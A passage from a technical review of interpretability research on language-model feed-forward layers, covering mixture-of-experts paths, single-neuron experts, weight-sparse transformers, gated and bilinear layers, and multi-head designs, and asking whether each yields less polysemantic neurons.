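Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A second model used the descriptions to recognise the texts on which each expert was active. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for always answering yes.

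Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, instead regard single experts as polysemantic and find clear meanings only in paths, the sequences of experts that process a token in successive layers. They recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path tended to have related meanings. The tokens on one path included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

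With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one should have something in common. They are often different words, though, which is more informative. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey split each hidden state into a part that affects routing and a part that doesn't, and grouped tokens by each part. Ten tokens from a group based on the first part included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the second. The router therefore seems to sort tokens more by their role in the text than by their spelling.

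The two studies are compatible if an expert contains many fairly clean neurons that serve different purposes. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found some support for this in six mixture-of-experts models. They measured a neuron's importance for a type of text, such as mathematics or medicine, by the size of what it adds to the output, which depends on its activation, the router's weight and the length of its value vector. Of the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples of the same type of text shared 58% to 74%, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. The neurons important for only one type lay in experts that also served other types.

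Those neurons made up 28% to 40% of the important ones. The rest were important for at least two of the nine groups of text. They aren't necessarily polysemantic, since some groups cover the same subject in a different format, and a neuron for commas would be useful in most groups. All six models are mixture-of-experts models, so the results of Zhou and colleagues don't show whether experts reduce sharing compared with a dense layer.

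### Experts with a single neuron

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) makes each expert a single neuron and removes the activation function. The resulting layer, sgatlin, has 16 parallel channels, each with its own neurons, and uses eight neurons from each channel for a given token.

In each channel, the layer chooses its eight neurons with product keys. It reduces the input to a query of 128 numbers, which all the channels share. For a channel with n neurons, it then multiplies the query by a learned matrix to get two lists of √n scores. Each neuron has its own pair of entries, one from each list, and its total score g_i is their sum. The layer picks the eight neurons with the highest totals. Only the top eight entries of each list can contribute to these totals, so the layer computes at most 64 sums. The largest version has 12,544 neurons per channel but needs only 224 scores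 to choose among them.

The channel's output is then

Σ_i g_i v_i (k_i·x),

summed over the eight chosen neurons. Suppose the lists are (3, 1) and (2, 0), so that four neurons have totals of 5, 3, 3 and 1. If the layer used only the top neuron, and its key had a match of −0.5 with the input, the output would be −2.5 times its value. With ReLU, it would be zero.

For a fixed set of selected neurons and scores, the layer acts as the matrix Σ_i g_i v_i k_iᵀ. This is the linear memory of Kohonen and Anderson, with at most 128 weighted pairs that change from token to token. The linear kernel is the least precise in the noise calculation, but the selection leaves little noise to remove. If the wanted pair is one of 128 with equal weights, the noise-to-signal ratio at a width of 768 is about 0.17, compared with 2 for a ReLU layer of 3,072 neurons.

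Schug compared sgatlin with other feed-forward layers at four training budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6×10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and trained models of several sizes at each budget. Sgatlin performed better than dense layers and was competitive with both ordinary experts and PEER. These budgets are small, and they are measured in operations instead of time. Current chips are much better suited to dense layers, so sgatlin may not save time.

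At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 18.19. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised it to 21.09 with ReLU, 20.84 with GELU and 20.64 with Swish. ReLU probably did badly because only 128 neurons take part, and it would set the contributions of many of them to zero. Replacing the selection method with PEER's had little effect, giving a perplexity of 18.30. A layer can therefore work well without a precise kernel if another mechanism decides which neurons take part.

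To interpret the layer, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The scores g_i identify the combination of neurons that the layer uses for a token, so Schug looked for tokens with similar scores. For "dog", the closest matches included "cat", "kitten" and "mouse", and for the name "Max" they were mostly other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were far away, and they had no apparent connection in meaning.

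Schug also tested whether these combinations affect what the model predicts. For example, turtles in the stories are usually slow. While the model processed "The turtle was", Schug could replace the scores with those from the same sentence about another noun, and measure how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate. It was larger when Schug replaced the scores at the noun than at "was", and largest when the replacement covered all four layers.

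These results are about combinations of neurons, and the study doesn't measure how many concepts a single neuron responds to. Each neuron can belong to many combinations, so it could be highly polysemantic even if every combination had a clear meaning. PEER's low scores on the chess test are another reason not to assume that a single-neuron expert has only one meaning.

### Few non-zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be non-zero, so sparse weights may not explain the whole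 effect.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measures interpretability with 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, the paper searches for the smallest set of units that can do it well while every other unit stays at its average activation. These units form a circuit, and its size is the number of non-zero weights that connect them. By this measure, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same training loss.

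One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers reasoned that long lists would dilute this signal, and the model did fail on them.

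Polysemanticity seems to be lower in these models, but it remains. Only some units in the quotation circuit had a single meaning across all the training text. The circuit's four main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them.

The method also reduces performance. For a given model size, leaving fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are too inefficient ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes scale and training cost as open problems.

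Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a clear purpose across all of a model's text. They set one weight to zero, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to describe those places. To test the description, they restored the weight only where the program predicted it mattered, and then only where the program predicted it didn't. A description is good if restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second, on text the language model has not seen.

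About 15% of the non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed this test reliably. For two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In the smallest Pythia model, it was 0.4%.

The main difference between the models is their number of non-zero weights, which these percentages don't show. The sparse story model has only about 20 for every 1,000 in the dense one. At these rates, about two of the 20 have a reliable description, compared with 15 of the 1,000. That leaves about 18 weights without one in the sparse model and about 985 in the dense model.

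A neuron with clean weights isn't necessarily clean either. If one of its input weights responds to quotation marks and another to the names of colours, each has a simple description, but the neuron responds to two unrelated concepts.

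## Does gating give cleaner neurons?

Most recent open language models use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two keys instead of one. According to the noise formula, this can make retrieval almost 200 times more precise than with ReLU, or no more precise, depending on whether inputs match both keys. Gating also lets a neuron respond to two unrelated concepts with opposite signs, which a ReLU neuron can't do.

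### A memory with two keys per neuron

The most common gated layer, SwiGLU, computes

FFN(x) = Σ_i v_i (g_i·x) Swish(k_i·x).

Each neuron has its usual key k_i and value v_i, plus a second key g_i. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a broad form of attention over fixed values, in which the product of the input's matches with the two keys replaces softmax. g_i·x affects only one neuron, whereas a router's weight applies to a whole expert. Papers disagree about which key is the "gate", so it is clearer to call k_i the Swish key and g_i the linear key.

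Since the linear key's match can be negative, a neuron can subtract its value as well as add it. Swish also dips slightly below zero for negative matches, which gives four cases:

| Match with Swish key | Match with linear key | Activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | Adds the value |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | Subtracts the value |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | Subtracts a little of the value |
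| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | Adds a little of the value |

With ReLU in place of Swish, the last two activations would be zero. Reversing the signs of both g_i and v_i leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, so whether a neuron "adds" or "subtracts" something is partly a convention. But the four cases can occur on different kinds of text, so anyone interpreting the neuron has to look at all of them.

### What gating does to the noise formula

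Zhong and colleagues include gating in their account of memory but don't calculate its noise. We can do so if we keep the earlier assumptions of random weights and no biases, treat Swish as ReLU, and give the query a length of √d.

When a wrong neuron's two keys are unrelated, its squared match with the query averages d for the linear key and d/2 for the Swish key after ReLU. The neuron's mean squared response is the product of these averages, d²/2. The strength of the right neuron's response depends on the query.

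Suppose the query equals k_i. Its match with k_i is d, but its match with the unrelated g_i is about √d, as for any random vector. The squared score is about d³, so the ratio is N/(2d), the same as for plain ReLU. If g_i were exactly perpendicular to k_i, the neuron would return nothing.

Suppose the two keys are perpendicular and the query lies halfway between them. Its match with each key is d/√2, so the score is d²/2 and the ratio falls to 2N/d². If the two keys are identical, the neuron computes squared ReLU and the ratio is 1.5N/d².

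| Keys | Query | Ratio | d = 768, N = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Matches only the Swish key | N/(2d) | 2 |
| Perpendicular | Matches both equally | 2N/d² | 0.010 |
| Identical | Equals both | 1.5N/d² | 0.008 |

A gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of two, so a layer with the same number of weights would have 2,048 neurons. That lowers each of these ratios by a third, but the layer also stores a third fewer pairs.

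If the two keys have a cosine of ρ, and the query lies halfway between them, the ratio is

2N(1 + 2ρ²) / (d²(1 + ρ)²).

This is lowest at ρ = ½, where it equals 4N/(3d²), and never exceeds 2N/d² for any ρ between 0 and 1. The angle between the keys therefore matters much less than whether the query matches both. The match can be loose, since the ratio is still about 0.32 when the keys are perpendicular and the query has a cosine of only 0.3 with each.

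*PowLU* (2026) points out that because SwiGLU multiplies two matches, its output approaches x² for large inputs. This growth amplifies outliers and can make training unstable, especially with low-precision numbers. The paper proposes a different activation function to limit the growth and reports competitive results.

### Two keys and two concepts

Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent two concepts. The table shows a gated neuron's activation for three choices of keys, again with ReLU in place of Swish.

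| Swish key | Linear key | a alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a + b | a + b | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| a + b | a − b | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A gated neuron with keys a and b detects a conjunction. If a is "France" and b is "capital", the neuron could add "Paris" only when both are present. A ReLU neuron with the key a + b needs a negative bias to do this. Gating could therefore make some neurons cleaner, especially in models without biases.

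But a gated neuron can still respond to unrelated concepts, as the last two rows show. With the keys a + b and a − b, the neuron adds its value for one concept and subtracts it for the other. This resembles the toy model in which one hidden unit represented two features with opposite signs. The keys a + b and a − b are perpendicular, just like a and b, so you can't tell from the angle between a neuron's keys whether it detects one conjunction or two separate concepts.

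### The two keys in trained models

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) measured the angles between each neuron's weight vectors in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. The two keys were nearly perpendicular in most neurons, but almost every layer had many exceptions.

They then sorted neurons by the direction of the value relative to the two keys, and counted a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as aligned:

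| Value relative to linear key | Value aligned with Swish key | Value not aligned with Swish key |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Not aligned | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might have a Swish key that detects that a verb is likely to come next, while its linear key and value both represent the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whatever signal for or against "review" is already in the input.

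In Llama-3.2-3B, about three quarters of the neurons had values aligned with neither key. Most of the others were conditional enrichment neurons, concentrated in the early-middle layers. Aligned neurons in late layers were more often depletion or proportional change neurons. These classes describe what a neuron does to its input, not how many concepts it responds to.

Gerstner and Schütze also found neurons whose two keys are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking". One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both keys indicate that this word is likely. Its strongest activation in their sample was on "Oh", just before "well". Two perpendicular keys can both be similar to a third direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Perpendicular keys that represent the same concept are the case in which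 the noise ratio falls to 2N/d².

Gerstner and Schütze argue that double checking makes detection more precise, because the neuron is positive only where both matches are positive, a quarter of the plane instead of half. But the neuron subtracts its value where the linear match is negative, so it is still active on half of the plane. The noise calculation also gives no advantage over using the same key twice. Perpendicular keys don't need a special explanation, because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular. The "well" neuron is one of six case studies from the last few layers, which Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected them to be interpretable.

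Training changes the angle between a neuron's two keys in at least one layer. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that the cosines of these angles had a spread of 0.24 in a trained first layer, compared with 0.12 at random initialisation, with positive and negative cosines equally common. For random inputs, a gated neuron's average activation is proportional to this cosine, and the neurons in this layer followed that pattern. The directions of their values tended to match the cosine's sign, so 2,080 of the 2,688 neurons pushed the output the same way on average. Together they produced a constant vector about 0.38 times as long as the layer's output. Part of what looks like retrieval in a gated layer may therefore be closer to an output bias.

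### A neuron with four cases

In *GLUScope* (2026), Gerstner and Schütze present a tool that shows a neuron's strongest examples separately for each combination of signs of its two matches. They demonstrate it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose value promotes "again" and whose two keys point away from "again". They expected from the weights alone that the two matches would usually have the same sign.

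On 20 million tokens of text, the Swish match was positive and the linear match negative 67.7% of the time, so the neuron usually subtracted its value. The strongest examples often came before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When both matches were negative, which happened 17.3% of the time, "again" was often the next word or at least a plausible one. For example, the neuron was active on "once", as in "once again". The Swish function's output was slightly negative in these cases, so its product with the linear match was positive and made "again" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the two cases with a positive linear match.

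This neuron's meaning is therefore clearest in a case that disappears if we treat Swish as ReLU. We would also miss this case if we looked only at the strongest positive and negative activations. Other neurons may behave similarly. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studies neurons that separate very similar inputs, and finds that they use negative matches to distinguish syntax.

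A broader sample also suggests that gated neurons remain polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weight vectors of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into several directions. To find each direction, the method searches for a vector close to the original weight vector that scores a few vocabulary words very high or low and most words near zero. It then masks those words and repeats the search, 50 times in all.

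One test of the directions in the Swish key had a language model describe each direction and write texts that did or didn't fit the description. In the two Llama layers, the texts that fit activated the neuron more strongly than the others for 71% and 58% of the descriptions. In Gemma the figures were 46% and 47%, and chance level was between 17% and 25%. Removing a single direction from a key reduced the neuron's response to texts that fit its description but largely preserved the response to other texts.

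These results are consistent with neurons responding to several concepts, but the number of directions doesn't measure how many. The method always searches 50 times, and several directions could describe the same concept. A direction that activates the neuron only weakly also passes the test, as long as it does so somewhat more than unrelated text.

### Bilinear layers

If we remove Swish and keep the product, we get a bilinear layer:

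FFN(x) = Σ_i v_i (g_i·x)(k_i·x).

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to analyse such a layer from its weights, without running it on any text. Choose a direction u in the output, such as the direction that makes one answer more likely. The layer's output in this direction is xᵀQx, where

Q = Σ_i (u·v_i) g_i k_iᵀ.

Only the symmetric part of Q affects the result. Its eigenvectors e_m are perpendicular directions of length 1, and with their eigenvalues λ_m they give

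xᵀQx = Σ_m λ_m (e_m·x)².

This describes the layer's output along u exactly. For example, a neuron with keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) computes (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) = x_1² − x_2². The eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, separate the two concepts that the neuron mixes, as in the example with a + b and a − b.

Two bilinear neurons could together compute the same function, one with (1, 0) as both keys and the other with (0, 1) as both keys and the opposite value. So the layer's function doesn't always determine which concepts its neurons mix. The method makes the layer easier to analyse by replacing its neurons, but it doesn't make the neurons themselves cleaner.

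In small classifiers of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and a handful of them preserved almost all of the accuracy. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors much easier to recognise, because without it they picked out stray pixels near the edges. The method also recovered the hidden rule of a classifier that output "true" for images similar to a particular digit or to its negative. One eigenvector was enough for this task. Because the image's dot product with it is squared, both kinds of image score highly.

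For language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that combines a negation such as "not" with a negative word to promote words such as "good". Two eigenvectors captured much of this behaviour, and the approximation based on them had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. In larger models, with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors also approximated most features well when the features were active.

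However, the quality of the approximation depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Pearce and colleagues also warn that eigenvectors aren't guaranteed to be monosemantic. The eigenvectors for a given output have to be perpendicular, so the method can't recover features that overlap, as those in superposition do, as separate eigenvectors of that output.

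After the same number of passes through the stories, the bilinear model did slightly worse, with a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.332 for a gated layer with ReLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With the same training time, the three were almost equal. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually changing its Swish function into a linear one during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

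### Better predictions, but cleaner neurons?

Gating became common because it improved predictions. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several activation functions in a model that filled in missing text. To keep the number of weights equal, the gated layers had 2,048 neurons and the others 3,072. After full training, the log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.683 with Swish and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A bilinear layer, which multiplies two matches without an activation function, reached 1.648, so most of the gain came from the multiplication.

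Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the reasons poorly understood, and looks for them in how gating affects training. Gating may also help by making retrieval cleaner. If that is the reason, squared ReLU should do about as well as SwiGLU, since their best-case noise is similar. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared the two in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The gap in training loss grew with model size but reached only about 1%. This is compatible with the noise calculation, but similar losses don't show that the two layers retrieve information in the same way.

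None of these experiments examined what individual neurons respond to, and nobody seems to have compared polysemanticity in gated and ungated language models of equal size. Ye and colleagues came closest by running the same automatic tests on gated models (Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1) and ungated ones (GPT-2 and Pythia-70M), but these models also differ in size and training data.

The human ratings may also understate how many concepts gated neurons respond to. The annotator saw only texts on which a neuron's activation was positive, and so would have missed any unrelated concept that made it negative.

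## Does splitting the layer into heads help?

Attention layers usually split their vectors into several heads, each of which matches keys in its own slice of the input, whereas feed-forward layers compare the whole input with each key. According to the noise formula, splitting a feed-forward layer into heads would make its retrieval less precise. Some multi-head designs still predict text better than ordinary layers, but studies of them did not examine what individual neurons respond to.

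### How a multi-head feed-forward layer works

The layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W_in and cuts the result into H slices z_1, …, z_H, each of width d/H. Each head then works as a small feed-forward layer on its own slice:

o_h = Σ_i v_i ReLU(k_i·z_h),

summed over the neurons of head h. The layer joins the H outputs into one vector of width d and multiplies it by a second matrix, W_out, which can mix the heads' results.

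Splitting the layer into H heads makes the keys and values H times shorter, so each head can have as many neurons as the whole unsplit layer for the same total number of weights, not counting the 2d² weights in W_in and W_out. A layer the size of GPT-2 small's would go from 3,072 neurons to 36,864, with 3,072 in each of 12 heads.

Each of these neurons is equivalent to a full-width neuron with a restricted key. Suppose d is 4, there are two heads, and W_in leaves the input unchanged. A neuron in the first head with the key (1, −1) then behaves like a full-width neuron with the key (1, −1, 0, 0). In general, the full-width keys of all the neurons in a head lie in the same d/H-dimensional subspace of the input space.

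### What the split costs in precision

If each head stores its own slice of N key-value pairs, d/H replaces d in the noise formula. For ReLU, the ratio rises from N/(2d) to NH/(2d), which is H times worse. For a gated neuron whose two keys both match the query, it rises from 2N/d² to 2NH²/d², which is H² times worse. The table gives the calculated ratios for N = 3,072 and d = 768, with the exponential's temperature set to the square root of the head width.

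| Heads | Width of each | ReLU | Gated, both keys match | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 2 | 0.010 | 2×10⁻²⁰ |
| 6 | 128 | 12 | 0.38 | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| 12 | 64 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 16 | 96 | 24 | 7.6 |

The exponential is so precise at full width that it can afford 12 heads, though not 48. ReLU has no precision to spare.

Zhong and colleagues point out that the output matrix could reduce the noise. If it averages H heads that share their keys and values, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of H. This works less well for ReLU, because its activations are never negative and so don't cancel. If 12 heads have different keys but the same values, averaging them lowers the ReLU ratio from 24 to about 9 rather than 2. An output bias could subtract most of the remaining noise and lower the ratio to about 1.4, but an unsplit layer with such a bias would do equally well. The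 12 heads would also store only as many pairs as one head.

### Heads in attention

Zhong and colleagues tested the trade-off in the attention layers of a model the size of GPT-2 small. They compared ordinary exponential attention with a version that uses the plain dot product, and replaced the softmax denominator in both with a separate normalisation for each head. Reducing the number of heads to one clearly improved the linear version but made the exponential version worse. This fits the calculation, in which a linear memory gains more from extra width than an exponential one. They describe the evidence as preliminary and did not repeat the test with feed-forward layers.

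The experiment doesn't show why exponential attention benefits from several heads. They may help by letting a token attend to several others at once, but *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) found an advantage even in tasks where each item has only one correct partner. Many small heads could encode more pairings than a few large ones with the same total key width, provided there were many more items than input dimensions. The advantage persisted in a trained one-layer transformer that used GPT-2's word vectors.

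Adler's result seems to contradict the noise formula because Adler's constructions use heads differently. Each head handles only some of the pairings, so it has fewer to keep apart. The layer then takes the highest score from any head, which keeps out the other heads' noise. Adler notes that if the layer added the scores instead, several heads would be equivalent to one larger head. A multi-head feed-forward layer doesn't reduce to a single head because each head contains a ReLU. But it has no step that removes the output of heads without the wanted pair, so their noise still reaches the layer's output.

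### Attention over learned parameters

The 2017 experiment that replaced feed-forward layers with attention over trained parameters used several heads. The table compares two versions with the original transformer on English-to-German translation, all with 65 million parameters.

| Layer | Key-value pairs | Perplexity | BLEU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward | 2,048 | 4.92 | 25.8 | 12 hours |
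| 8 heads of width 64 | 1,536 per head | 4.92 | 25.5 | 16 hours |
| 16 heads of width 64 | 512 per head | 4.86 | 25.9 | 16 hours |

The version with more heads and fewer pairs per head did only slightly better. The experiment also replaced ReLU with softmax, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the heads.

The merged layers that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built two years later had eight heads of width 64, each with its own persistent vectors. They likened this to several small feed-forward layers working in parallel. The merged layers also used softmax, so they don't isolate the effect of the heads either.

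### Multi-head mixtures of experts

In *Multi-Head Mixture-of-Experts*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) cut each token's vector into slices, one per head, and let a router send each slice to an expert separately. All the heads shared the same experts. With eight experts, perplexity on English text fell from 14.82 for an ordinary mixture of experts to 12.72 with four heads. Of the head counts they tried, six was best, with slices of width 128 and a perplexity of 12.41. With 12 heads of width 64, perplexity rose to 13.28.

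The matrices around the experts were essential to this gain. Adding them to an ordinary mixture hardly helped (14.77), and slicing the vector without them gave only 13.97. The input's raw coordinates probably don't divide into useful groups until W_in rearranges them.

However, the comparison was unfair, as *MH-MoE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained later that year. The original design enlarged the experts to make up for the weights they lost by being narrower. But each token passes through the experts once per head, so the model with four heads needed about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary mixture. At equal computation and size, the gain was much smaller. Perplexity was 10.90 for an ordinary mixture, 10.74 for one with twice as many experts of half the size, 10.70 with two heads and 10.51 with three.

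More recent designs use heads partly to save time. Cui, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel*, gave each slice its own router and experts. This lets the model send the slices to different processors before any routing, so the traffic between processors is always balanced. Their models performed as well as ordinary mixtures and trained up to 1.61 times as fast. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) instead uses several routers to choose the experts. For each chosen expert, it combines several views of the input according to the routers' scores, so the expert has to run only once.

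### Why the plain design stops scaling

Zhang and colleagues tested heads in dense feed-forward layers, which use every neuron. They used SwiGLU instead of ReLU and compared models with about the same number of parameters. At 128 million parameters, the plain multi-head layer had a lower loss than an ordinary SwiGLU layer. At 370 million, this advantage disappeared, with losses of 3.031 and 3.030.

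They attribute this to the ratio of neurons per head to head width. Larger models have more neurons per layer, but the head width stays at 128, a common choice in attention. The ratio is 16 at 128 million parameters, 21 at 370 million and 45 at 1.3 billion. In an ordinary SwiGLU layer it is about 2.7.

Their remedy, FlashMHF, divides each head's neurons into E small sub-networks and weights them according to the input:

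o_h = Σ_e r_e(z_h) Σ_{i in e} v_i (g_i·z_h) Swish(k_i·z_h).

The head calculates the weights r_e by scoring each sub-network, applying a sigmoid to each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. This resembles a mixture of experts, except that the head runs all its sub-networks. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has 16 heads, each with 15 sub-networks of 384 neurons. Each sub-network has three neurons per input dimension, close to the usual ratio.

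The ratio of neurons to head width also appears in the noise formula, where the noise ratio for ReLU is half of it. From 128 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the calculated noise ratio would rise from 8 to 22.5. Equal weights on the sub-networks would leave it at 22.5, but if the sub-network that holds the wanted pair gets a weight of 0.25 and the other 14 share the rest equally, it falls to about 2.5.

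This connection is an inference. Zhang and colleagues explain the ratio by earlier findings on the best proportions for feed-forward layers and don't mention retrieval noise. One of their control experiments also counts against the connection. A layer with sub-networks but only one head had a loss of 3.062, higher than the ordinary layer's. According to the noise formula, weighting the sub-networks should reduce noise in this layer too, or at worst leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues again attribute the higher loss to a ratio far from its best value, presumably because each sub-network has too few neurons for its wide input. If noise were the only problem, a lower ratio would always be better.

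### Results up to 1.3 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues trained the 370-million-parameter models on 60 billion tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion. The table shows the loss on a collection of books and the average score on six tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Layer | Loss, 370M | Tasks, 370M | Loss, 1.3B | Tasks, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SwiGLU | 3.030 | 39.92 | 2.843 | 41.75 |
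| Plain multi-head, width 128 | 3.031 | 40.14 | – | – |
| FlashMHF, width 64 | 3.046 | 40.32 | 2.849 | 41.70 |
| FlashMHF, width 128 | 3.014 | 40.48 | 2.793 | 43.35 |
| FlashMHF, width 256 | 3.029 | 39.92 | 2.799 | 42.66 |
| Learned keys and values with softmax | 3.334 | 38.10 | – | – |

With heads of width 128, FlashMHF improved perplexity by about 0.3 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger. Heads of width 64 gave slightly higher loss than no heads.

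A plain multi-head layer also needs a lot of memory, because it stores a separate list of activations for every head. FlashMHF avoids this by processing a block of neurons at a time and adding each block's contribution to a running total, which works because the layer's output is a sum over key-value pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that peak memory is three to five times lower than for an ordinary layer, although in their detailed measurements the reduction ranges from 1.4 times for short texts to 3.3 times for the longest. FlashMHF was up to 8% faster on long texts but slightly slower on the shortest ones.

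The layer with learned keys and values is close to the 2017 design, yet it did far worse than the ordinary layer. It used softmax with eight heads of width 128, so according to the noise formula it should have been far more precise than the other memories. The result fits Zhong and colleagues' view that a feed-forward layer doesn't need a precise kernel. Zhang and colleagues blame the competition that softmax creates between neurons.

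The scale of the weights may also have contributed. The 2017 researchers enlarged their learned keys and values to match the size of ordinary activations, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues made a similar adjustment. Zhang and colleagues list the same small starting scale for all their models. The translation experiments with softmax showed that a feed-forward layer can do badly just because its output is too small. The ordinary layer was also a stronger baseline than in 2017, since it used SwiGLU instead of ReLU.

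### What heads might do to the neurons

Zhang and colleagues suggest that, without softmax, a layer can learn "a much richer and more disentangled set of features", but they measured only loss, task scores, speed and memory. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing this by looking at routing. Their eight-head model sent slices of words with several meanings to a larger number of different experts than slices of other words. This doesn't show how many concepts activate a single neuron.

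Heads could make neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts if W_in sorts features into groups. For example, if it sends features of computer code to one head and features of French text to another, a neuron in the first head can't respond to French, whatever its key is. The layer also has H times as many neurons for the same number of weights, which could ease a shortage of neurons.

But if W_in passes many features through every head, the features have to overlap more. In a full-width layer of 3,072 neurons with random keys, a neuron's largest match with a wrong key was about 13% of its match with its own key. In a slice of width 64, it is about 44%. A neuron could then respond quite strongly to a few unrelated inputs, and an annotator might notice them among its top examples. This would explain more directly than the original conjecture how imprecise retrieval could produce polysemantic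 neurons, although trained keys may avoid such overlaps.

Similarly, Zhong and colleagues suggest that heads could increase superposition. But more overlap between features wouldn't necessarily let the layer store much more knowledge, because its capacity depends mainly on its number of weights, which splitting hardly changes.

Sharing neurons between heads, as in the mixture by Wu and colleagues, adds another source of polysemanticity. In the example with four dimensions and two heads, a shared neuron with the key (1, −1) has the full-width key (1, −1, 0, 0) for the first slice and (0, 0, 1, −1) for the second. These keys are perpendicular and could represent unrelated concepts. The neuron's value also goes to a different part of the output for each head, so anyone interpreting the neuron would have to examine each head separately. FlashMHF and the design by Cui and colleagues avoid this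 by giving every head its own neurons.

Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both got their best results with heads of width 128, although the noise formula favours the widest possible heads. Narrower heads must therefore have some other advantage, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is specialisation. But a specialised head can still contain polysemantic neurons, just as an expert can.
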